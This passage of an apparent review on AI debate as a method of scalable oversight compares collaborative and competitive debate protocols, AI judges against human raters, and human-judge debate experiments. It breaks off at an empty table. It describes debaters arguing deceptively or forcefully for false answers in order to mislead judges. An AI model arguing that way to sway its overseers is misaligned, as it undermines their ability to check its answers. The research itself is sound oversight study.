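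The table gives no counts, but the percentages suggest that they are small. In the first row, 17.6%, 38.2% and 44.1% fit 6, 13 and 15 errors out of 34, and no smaller total fits all three. The smallest totals that fit the other rows are 12, 10, 7 and 2. The true totals could be multiples of these, but if these are the true totals, the table covers 65 errors, of which collaborative debate named 29, DeepSeek-R1 alone 26, competitive debate 23 and Llama alone 16.

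On these counts, collaborative debate named three more of the 65 errors than DeepSeek-R1, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Even if it named every error that DeepSeek-R1 named and three more, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance a quarter of the time. Collaborative debate named six more errors than competitive debate. If it named every error that competitive debate named and six more, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it instead missed one error that competitive debate named and named seven that competitive debate missed, the figure would be 7%.

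The categories differ from the four that the annotators marked. Chen and colleagues describe the step that produced them only as "extracting human-annotated error categories". They must have regrouped the annotators' notes, and the grouping seems to leave a lot out. The annotators found faulty reasoning in 35 of GPT-4's math responses, but the figures in the row for calculation errors fit a total of only two. Some of the 35 may be in other rows, or their errors may not have been in calculation.

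### Catching an error and naming it

The category table becomes more informative next to the verdicts. The first version's F1 and F2 scores for this pair determine how many of GPT-4's 140 math responses each method flagged. The last column below shows the inferred counts from the category table:

| Method | Wrong responses flagged, of 87 | Correct responses flagged, of 53 | Annotated errors named, of 65 |
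|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 86 | 44 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 26 |
| Competitive debate | 37 | 16 | 23 |
| Collaborative debate | 84 | 34 | 29 |

The columns aren't exactly comparable, because one response can contain several errors and Chen and colleagues may have rerun some debates between versions, but the contrast is large. Llama flagged 99% of the wrong responses and identified only about 25% of the annotated errors, so most of its correct verdicts probably came with a reason the annotators didn't give. Some of those reasons may have pointed to real errors that the annotators left out. But Llama also flagged 83% of the correct responses, so many of its objections were probably wrong.

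Collaborative debate flagged 84 wrong responses and named 29 of the annotated errors, while competitive debate flagged 37 and named 23. The comparison depends on what counted as naming an error. If an error counted only when the judge answered "error", competitive debate gave the annotators' reason for most of the errors it caught, and collaborative debate did so for fewer than half. If an error also counted when a losing debater named it, competitive transcripts contained nearly as many of the annotated errors as collaborative ones, but the judge often failed to act on them. Neither reading is evidence that collaborative debate explains a given error much better.

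Llama, the weaker model and the judge for this pair, named only 16 errors alone. Both kinds of debate with DeepSeek-R1 improved on that, and collaborative debate improved on it more. An overseer who trusts only Llama might value this gain. However, Chen and colleagues analyzed debate transcripts for this table, and these include DeepSeek-R1's own arguments, so the gain may reflect what DeepSeek-R1 wrote, whether or not Llama understood it.

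### Other explanations for the lead

The most obvious alternative is that collaborative debate simply catches more errors. A method's overall annotation match rate is the share of errors it catches multiplied by the share of those for which it gives the annotator's reason. Suppose both protocols give that reason for half of the errors they catch. With the verdicts above, collaborative debate would match 48% of all annotations and competitive debate 21%. A bar chart of these rates would make collaborative debate's explanations look much better, even though the two protocols' explanations would be equally good.

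Transcript length may also contribute. When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama on math problems, the collaborative transcripts averaged 13,259 tokens, 16% more than the competitive ones (11,449). This difference is probably too small to matter much by itself, but the collaborative prompt also affects what the debaters write about. At two to four checks per turn, two debaters make 8 to 16 checks over two rounds, though some may be repeats. The Marla item has 11 requirements (seven general and four specific to the item), so the debaters could cover nearly all of them.

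Checking every requirement is a sensible way to look for errors, but it can inflate annotation match. An explanation that declared all 11 requirements broken would include everything in the annotators' note on GPT-4's response, but it would be mostly false. A fair score would therefore have to count false objections as well as matches. The annotators' notes are not enough for this, because they describe no errors in the correct responses, and the collaborative judge flagged 34 of those 53.

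Quotations could have a similar effect. The collaborative prompt asks for two to four quotations from the requirements in each turn. The annotators often described an error by repeating the words of the broken requirement, as in their complaint that the Marla problem doesn't involve "rounding off to the nearest whole number". If a debater quotes the same words, a careless scorer could count this as a match, even if the debater is arguing that the solution meets the requirement.

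Finally, the scoring model may be biased toward the collaborative style. The fixed layout of checks, concessions and self-audit looks careful, and a model might rate explanations in that layout as closer to expert reasoning whether or not they identify the right error.

Chen and colleagues could test some of these alternatives by scoring the explanations, and not just the verdicts, from the runs in which they removed the quotation checks, the stated confidence and the self-audit. This would show whether the explanations' match with human annotations depends on those features. A stronger test would give competitive debaters the same layout and number of checks, so that only the debaters' goals differed.

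Used alone, without the collaborative layout, DeepSeek-R1 came within about three errors of collaborative debate, which suggests that format isn't the only thing that matters. The debate itself also seems to have added little to what DeepSeek-R1 could already explain.

### Comparing explanations of the same errors

A better test would start with the wrong responses that both judges flagged, so that neither protocol scores higher just for catching more. For Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on math problems, there are 34 to 37 such responses, because the competitive judge caught 37 of the 87 wrong responses and the collaborative judge missed three.

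The scorer would then read only the judge's explanation of each verdict. If the collaborative debaters agreed from the start, someone would have to prompt the judge for an explanation or leave the response out. Rewriting all the explanations in the same plain style, at about the same length and without quotation marks, could hide which protocol produced each one. The scorer would record which of the annotator's errors each explanation mentions and how many false objections it contains. People should check at least a sample of these scores.

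With about 35 responses, such a test could detect only a large difference. If just six responses had one explanation that named the annotated error and one that didn't, all six would have to favor the same protocol for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Using all three tasks and more pairs of debaters would help detect smaller differences.

This restriction may leave out the subtle errors, where collaboration might help most, because the errors that a competitive judge catches may be the obvious ones. Looking separately at the wrong responses that only the collaborative judge flagged (between 47 and 50 in the example above) would address this. If the judge's explanations for these responses usually describe the annotated error, then collaboration uncovered errors that competition missed. If they usually describe some other error that doesn't exist, the judge was right only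 because it answers "error" so often.

This second comparison may matter more to an overseer than the first. It would help settle whether collaborative debate's high F2 score reflects better detection.

### Evidence from other studies

Jiang and colleagues also found that cooperation beats competition, but their main result is about how accurately the judge chooses answers, not whether its reasons resemble a person's. That result therefore isn't evidence for or against the claim about explanations.

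The closest precedent for a human check of debate explanations is Kamoi and colleagues' analysis of explanations by single models. They read 300 explanations, covering five models' explanations for 20 of GPT-4's responses in each task. They sorted these by whether the verdict was correct and whether the reasoning was correct, insufficient, wrong or missing. The three open models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations but made mistakes, especially on the math problems.

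Their scheme handles partial matches better than a simple yes or no. For example, they classified GPT-4's partly matching explanation of the Marla error as insufficient. Applying the scheme to debates would not take long. For one pair of debaters, 20 responses per task under two protocols would give 120 explanations. At six minutes each, the time the annotators needed to check a full response, this would take 12 hours.

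*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is another possible source of annotations. Its datasets of annotated errors are intended for research on scalable oversight methods such as debate, critique (in which a model points out flaws for the judge) and prover-verifier games (in which one model writes solutions for another to check). People can check ReaLMistake's responses without expert knowledge, so a second dataset with harder problems would show whether collaborative debate still matches experts' reasons where people most need help.

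## People's ratings of explanations, and whether AI judges agree with them

Asking people to rate an explanation tests it more directly than checking how well it matches annotations. Chen and colleagues did not collect such ratings, so the evidence from human raters comes from other studies, in which several models work on an explanation or hold a debate. Some of these studies also had an AI judge rate the same material, which shows whether the judge could replace the human raters.

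### Explanations that several models produced

*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, Multi-Agent Debate Refinement, which it uses to explain verdicts on political claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo first writes an explanation of why a claim is true or false. Two debaters list the errors in it, then revise their lists after reading each other's. A judge checks whether the lists agree but doesn't decide which debater is right. Once the judge finds that they agree, or the rounds run out, another model corrects the explanation.

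"Faithful" here means that the explanation keeps to the evidence the model received. Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had passed two qualification tests, read explanations of 20 claims and marked each sentence for nine kinds of error, such as inventing a person or overgeneralizing. GPT-4 Turbo rated the explanations of all 445 claims in the test set from 1 to 5, using four versions of the prompt:

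| How the model wrote the explanation | Faithful according to people, of 20 | Errors people found | GPT-4 Turbo's average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 4 | 25 | 4.70–4.92 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 42 | 4.76–4.96 |
| Self-refinement | 4 | 32 | 4.70–4.89 |
| Debate refinement | 6 | 17 | 4.82–4.99 |

Debate refinement left the fewest errors, but it produced only two more faithful explanations out of 20 than the next-best method. GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly full marks to everything. With three of the four rating prompts, it even rated explanations from step-by-step reasoning above those from the single prompt, although people found far more errors in the step-by-step ones. Kim and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4 Turbo and people agreed on individual explanations, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau ranged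 from 0.008 to 0.150 and was highest when GPT-4 Turbo was given the list of error types and rated one sentence at a time.

In one of their published examples of such a debate, the claim was that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a certain list of jokes. The first explanation correctly reported that the claim "suggests" this. Both debaters still ended up listing that sentence as an error because the claim is false, and the wording was changed to "falsely suggests" in the final version. Self-refinement led to almost the same change.

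*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina et al., 2025) uses criticism without debate. A generator writes an explanation, a critic comments on it and suggests a better one, and the generator then revises the original. The comparison was again with self-refinement, in which a model revises its explanation using only its own feedback. Thirty-two crowdworkers rated explanations for ten commonsense questions and ten health claims, with two raters per explanation. They judged whether each explanation contained misinformation and rated its coherence and insight from 1 to 5.

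On the commonsense questions, a critic made explanations more coherent. Llama 3 70B scored 2.80 with self-refinement and between 4.05 and 4.50 with a critic. On the health claims, its coherence fell from 4.35 to 3.45 or 3.15 when a different model criticized it, and rose to 4.55 only when Llama 3 also played the critic. Wang and colleagues conclude that, outside the models' expertise, the method helps only if one model plays both roles. The ratings for the other generator, Qwen2-7B, are mixed. Its health explanations were most coherent (4.20) with Llama 3 as the critic, but these also had the worst score for misinformation, 0.25 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.75 for self-refinement.

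These ratings are not very reliable. Agreement between the two raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.45 on the commonsense questions and 0.39 on the health claims. All the misinformation scores are multiples of 0.25, but 20 yes-or-no ratings would allow steps of 0.05, so the scores may be based on fewer ratings. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some raters accepted health explanations because they sounded plausible and the raters could not check them. They mention a correlation between the ratings and automatic scores from TIGERScore, a language model trained to list mistakes, but the main text does not include the size of the correlation.

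### Ratings of whole debates

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, asked people to rate debates instead of explanations. The models played city planning stakeholders or political figures and tried to reach a shared position. For each of the two topics, annotators compared 60 pairs of transcripts and chose the transcript in each pair with the better deliberation, whether or not they liked its conclusion. Three annotators judged each pair. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

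An AI judge preferred the same transcript as the majority of annotators in 56% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on at most 60 pairs, so the lower end of that range is indistinguishable from guessing. Pitre and colleagues did better with formulas that track how the debaters' positions change, measuring whether debaters respond to one another, whether one dominates, and whether agreement comes gradually or all at once. The average of the formulas matched the annotators in 70% to 75% of cases.

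The comparison favors the formulas, because the researchers told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which are largely what the formulas measure. The formulas also rely on an AI judge, since a model scores how well each message justifies its position. Perhaps AI judges are more useful for scoring one message at a time than for comparing whole debates, much as GPT-4 Turbo did better on single sentences.

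Pitre and colleagues repeated the test on 100 exam questions with known answers. The formulas' average correlated more strongly with whether the debate reached the right answer (0.52 to 0.57) than the AI judge's score did (0.35 to 0.39). When most debaters started out wrong, debates that scored well on the formulas still reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those that scored badly. So the qualities people value in a debate are somewhat related to its accuracy, at least when the debaters are trying to agree.

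### Does the explanation match the rater's own reasoning?

None of these ratings measures whether an explanation follows the reasoning the rater would have used, which is perhaps the most literal meaning of "human-aligned". A rater who rejected the word problem about Marla's laps because nothing gets rounded might find an explanation about relative speed clear, correct and convincing, even though they reasoned differently.

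A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that asked raters about this directly. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, comes fairly close. It gave participants a description of an AI designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would. 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer this AI, assuming the alternatives were equally accurate. But a significant majority preferred it in only 5 of 16 domains, including bail decisions and military targeting. The participants responded only to a description of an AI and did not compare any explanation with their own.

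A simple, direct test would have raters write down why they accept or reject an answer, then read an explanation and mark whether it gives the same reason. The order matters because reading a fluent explanation first could persuade them that they had already thought the same.

### AI judges in place of human raters

The largest of these comparisons between AI judges and people is in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which used 631 opening debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side, and 23 models then rated the same speeches. The larger models tended to rank the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another.

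However, the stronger models gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches generated with GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. A researcher using this judge would correctly conclude that people prefer the experts' speeches, but would greatly overestimate by how much.

Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so we don't know whether people would agree. GPT-4.1 wrote in neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, whereas the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the layout may have influenced the judges.

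Agreement looks weaker on explanations. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compares three AI judges with people who rated models' explanations of their own answers. No correlation between a judge's ratings and people's ratings was statistically significant, and the highest was about 0.5. The published p-values imply that each correlation covers just 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, agreed closely with each other about trustworthiness (r = 0.86), but the third, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with neither. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore no substitute for checking their ratings against people's.

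*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used AI judges to assess passages meant to justify predictions about cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The judges' agreement with a legal expert was mostly fair at best (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and the sample of 30 documents was too small for even that result to be reliable. The expert's judgments were consistent, but the models often disagreed about the same document.

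When an AI judge agrees poorly with human ratings, this is partly because people also disagree about what makes a good explanation. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), human evaluators scored models' explanations of which laws apply to a case, and the kappa between evaluators was only 0.31. An AI judge with a kappa of 0.3 against one of those evaluators would agree with that evaluator about as well as another person would.

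More capable models don't always agree more closely with people. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compares ratings of several kinds of explanation for machine-learning models. On its objective measures, people and a small Mistral model both scored some kinds significantly better than others, while GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly between kinds.

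Most of these judges are one or more generations old. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026) examines the reasons 14 models gave for their ratings. The models stood in for people who had been rejected by a classifier and told what they could change to be accepted. For 10 of the models, calling a change feasible was clearly associated with greater willingness to make it, and for 11, calling the effort disproportionate was associated with less. Both patterns fit what people have said, but the comparison uses only 13 quotations from people, and GPT-6 Astra alone labeled the models' reasons. The humanlike relationship between reasons and ratings is encouraging, but it does not show that a model would give a particular explanation the same rating as a person.

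### Agreement on averages and on single cases

An AI judge can reproduce people's average ratings while being useless on individual explanations. In this invented example, people and an AI judge rate four explanations from each of two protocols:

| | No. 1 | No. 2 | No. 3 | No. 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate, people | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Collaborative debate, AI judge | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
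| Competitive debate, people | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Competitive debate, AI judge | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The averages are identical, so a researcher who only wants to know which protocol people prefer would get the right answer from the AI judge. But the judge's ratings differ from people's by two points on every explanation, and the correlation over all eight is exactly zero. If the judge had to pick the two best collaborative explanations to show an overseer, it would pick the two that people liked less.

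An AI judge's ratings can also correlate perfectly with people's ratings without ever matching them, as when people rate four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the judge rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Studies that report only a correlation can therefore be misleading. Of the 54 AI judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a test of whether they agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Agreement between people was high, with an average kappa of 0.80.

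Sternlicht and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure can rank judges differently. Llama 3.1 70B ranked the speeches better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B but had a lower kappa, because kappa depends on how a judge spreads its scores and the smaller model's spread was closer to people's. Ranking matters more when comparing protocols. But if explanations are accepted or rejected at a fixed score, a judge whose scores are two points below people's would reject many that people would accept.

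### Questions on which people divide

Averages also hide disagreement among raters. An average of 3 could mean that everybody gave a 3, or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 5. In the second case, an AI judge that confidently gives a 3 matches none of the raters. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) examined how models handle questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. They collected about 900 questions of seven types and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

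The models often stayed neutral when asked a question directly, with "debatable" among the options. They were neutral far less often when they had to judge between two short answers, one on each side, and could declare a tie. Neutrality fell in all 35 combinations of model and question type, including a drop of 75 percentage points for GPT-4o on matters of taste. Judging a debate had a similar effect in 32 of the 35 combinations.

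How often a debate ended in a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model the debaters used. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debate.

That claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A judge can find one answer better argued without agreeing with it, and the judges were prompted to assess qualities such as depth and relevance. The rate of ties also isn't enough to determine whether a judge chose the same side each time. The practical problem remains, because an overseer can see from the verdict which answer won, but not that people would have been split. Where human labels were available, judges that gave more consistent verdicts matched the spread of people's answers less closely.

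### Order, length and tone

Some of the gap between AI judges and people comes from features unrelated to the quality of an argument. The best known is order, which also affected the models that Kamoi and colleagues tested. Radharapu and colleagues had the debate judge read the arguments in both orders and averaged the results. This keeps order from favoring one side overall, but it does not improve the judge. A judge that always picks the argument it reads first will choose Alice once and Bob once, giving them equal scores regardless of what they argued.

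AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so Radharapu and colleagues limited each answer to 100 words. In the preferences that Pitre and colleagues collected, people preferred the longer debate only 48% to 53% of the time, so a judge that rewards length would disagree with people for no good reason. One-word answers cause a different problem. GPT-4o gave them very low scores whichever side they took, which made it look neutral when it had nothing to assess.

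The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one model states the correct answer plainly, and another defends a false answer in forceful, emotional language that admits no doubt. Both have the same word limit. The judge sees them in random order, picks one and states its confidence. A judge that picks the false answer may have been swayed by the tone, or it may not know the correct answer. Separating these two explanations would require a second round in which both models write plainly.

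Chen and colleagues try to control tone by instructing collaborative debaters to be "scholarly, concise, evidence-first". This should discourage bluster, but a judge that favors a scholarly tone would be as biased as one that favors a forceful tone.

### Convincing explanations that are unfaithful or wrong

People have their own weaknesses as raters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation, which was either the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, a summary of that reasoning, a case for the answer, or a case for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek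 V3, wrote the cases afterwards.

Participants rated whether what they read helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for arguments in favor of the answer, which a different model had written, and only 56.5% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. Palod and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of what it did. But a justification that another model wrote afterwards cannot be a report of that process, and participants found it the most informative about the process. Human ratings are therefore close to useless for measuring faithfulness.

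Participants who found the original reasoning helpful were also more likely to judge the answer correct, doing so 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not find it helpful. Their judgments were less often right, at 55.8% compared with 66.7%.

The paper's wider claim, that one-sided explanations increase false trust, has less support. People accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers when they read an argument for the answer and 54.2% when they read no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest when people read no explanation, because explanations led them to accept many more of the correct answers.

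Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, offer clearer evidence that an argument can make a wrong answer more plausible. They took 100 commonsense questions and had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each. People then rated how plausible a single answer was, from 1 to 5. An argument in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, but lowered those of right answers by 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the set of questions. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers take it to be merely plausible.

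Together, these effects made people's ratings distinguish less between right and wrong answers. Without arguments, people rated the right answers 1.8 points higher than the wrong ones on questions about social situations and 1.9 points higher on general commonsense. With an argument in favor of each answer, the gap shrank to about 1 point on both. With arguments both for and against each answer, it was 1.0 points on social situations and 1.5 on commonsense, still smaller than without arguments. Adding the opposing argument therefore does not automatically undo the influence of a bad one, although it might help an overseer facing a hard question more than it helped these people, who already knew most of the answers and had little to learn from the arguments.

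The same arguments raised AI raters' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as people's. They also raised AI raters' ratings of right answers, whereas people's had fallen. Models from other companies reacted much like OpenAI's, so the effect is not mainly due to models preferring text by a related model. An AI judge used in place of people would overestimate how much a bad argument misleads them, and its ratings would not reflect how an unnecessary argument weakens their belief in a good answer.

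A convincing explanation can also be useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They rated a language model's explanations more favorably than any other kind of help. Those explanations also led them to correct the most AI errors, 47.5% compared with 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer.

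The closest evidence on debates comes from *Beyond Detection* (2025), in which teams of models debated news claims using evidence from Wikipedia and AI judges gave a verdict. Participants who read the debate and a correct verdict moved toward the truth. When the verdict was wrong, they moved away from the truth and judged the claims less accurately. On a scale from 1 to 7, their belief in false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44, and their belief in true claims fell from 4.28 to 2.95. Participants saw the verdict together with the debate, so the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the verdict. A professional fact-check lowered belief in the false claims to 2.97 on its own, but only to 3.35 when participants also saw the misleading debate.

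## Experiments in which people judge debates

The most direct evidence on how much debates improve decisions comes from experiments in which people read a debate and then decide. Most of these studies also gave similar debates to AI judges, which shows whether they respond as people do.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help other people, who had not read the whole text, find the right answer. Neither side could reply to the other, so the team added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still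 did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the science-fiction stories that the questions were about, but they could show the judge short quotations that software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges usually started with close to 50% confidence in each answer, and chose the right one in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

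This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more useful as models get better at arguing and deceiving.

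Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made AI debaters more persuasive by generating 16 drafts of each argument and having a model pick the most convincing one. The questions were of the same kind, and the debaters could again show checked quotations:

| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
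| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the AI judge throughout, but debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 percentage points. Consultancy, however, helped people much more than it helped the AI judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explained that this AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Always accepting that answer would make a judge right half the time, so some of debate's lead over consultancy comes from how readily this judge accepts what the consultant says.

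Being able to question the debaters made no difference to people's accuracy. However, people's confidence did indicate how likely they were to be right. When Khan and colleagues excluded answers given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and people answered 94% of those correctly.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen partly for the quality of their explanations, so the judges were not typical readers. The researchers expect debate to work only when debaters can show evidence that the judge can trust. Without checked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

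### Debates about COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions, unlike the plot of an unfamiliar story. They collected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

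Participants first judged whether a claim was true. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing a randomly assigned side, and judged the claim again. The models could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, but participants could not open them. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| Participants | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
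|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the improvement was greatest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 percentage points. That figure is the gap between their accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream participants and skeptics. The gap is wide for mainstream participants because consultancy made them less accurate. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points in favor of debate and was not significant (p = 0.2).

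Most of the harm came from consultants with the wrong answer. When one of them argued against a participant's correct judgment, mainstream participants kept that judgment 39.5% of the time and skeptics 60.9%. Skeptics accepted a correct consultant's objections almost as often as mainstream participants did (72.1% compared with 77.5%), so stubbornness alone does not explain the difference.

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After consultancy, people scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence.

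The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then selected 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practiced. Both groups started with similar accuracy, so the debate judges knew little more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This weakness affects debate's 10-point lead over consultancy but not the 7-point gain from debate.

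### AI judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also gave the claims to AI judges. Some versions of GPT-4o received a persona based on a participant, with details such as age, education and politics, and the person's answers to questions about COVID-19. In one condition the debaters could read the persona and adapt their arguments to it. These are the accuracies after a debate:

| Judge | Accuracy |
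|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona shown to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with personas could provide more reliable oversight than people. It is not obvious why a persona should help, since it adds no medical knowledge and many of the personas included false beliefs.

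The personas also did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people they were based on. GPT-4o agreed with the human judge in 67.9% of debates without a persona and 66.1% with one. Because both judges are usually right, they would agree about 58% of the time without personas and 61% with them even if they made their mistakes independently. The personas therefore raised accuracy but, if anything, made GPT-4o a worse stand-in for a particular person. In consultancies, by contrast, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

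### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on these topics, which included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government only funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

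Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debater with the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In a published example, one side cites Concorde's commercial flights and the other insists that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters had no sources to quote, so readers had to rely on general knowledge and on how coherent the arguments were.

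The five experiments with people had 507 participants. Each person judged a single case, and roughly half started with the wrong general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft don't exist. These are the results for people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
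| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The gain from debate is significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and the change after consultancy is not, but this doesn't establish that debate is better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference in people. On the published counts, a standard test of final accuracy gives p ≈ 0.25, and a test of the gains gives p ≈ 0.03 without correction for the study's many comparisons.

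The test of gains may favor debate because the debate group started below 50%. If people who knew nothing had guessed again, their accuracy would have risen toward 50%, whereas the consultancy group was already there. But people who guess again should abandon right and wrong answers equally often. After a debate, people changed 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones, so debate did move them toward the truth. After a consultancy, they changed wrong and right answers at about the same rate (41% and 44%).

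Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges, so including them gives a better estimate of debate's effect. Of the 324 people in total, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, so the gain is closer to 10 points than to 16. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. In this larger sample, debate's lead over consultancy is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.1), mainly because only 80 people took part in a consultancy.

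Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while after a debate it rose from 58 to 68. An overseer who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask someone else to check it.

Carro and colleagues then tested whether reading a debate also helps people judge related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before reading the debate and 58.4% after. The researchers describe this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

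### AI judges on the same questions

Eight AI judges also read the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, they performed as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
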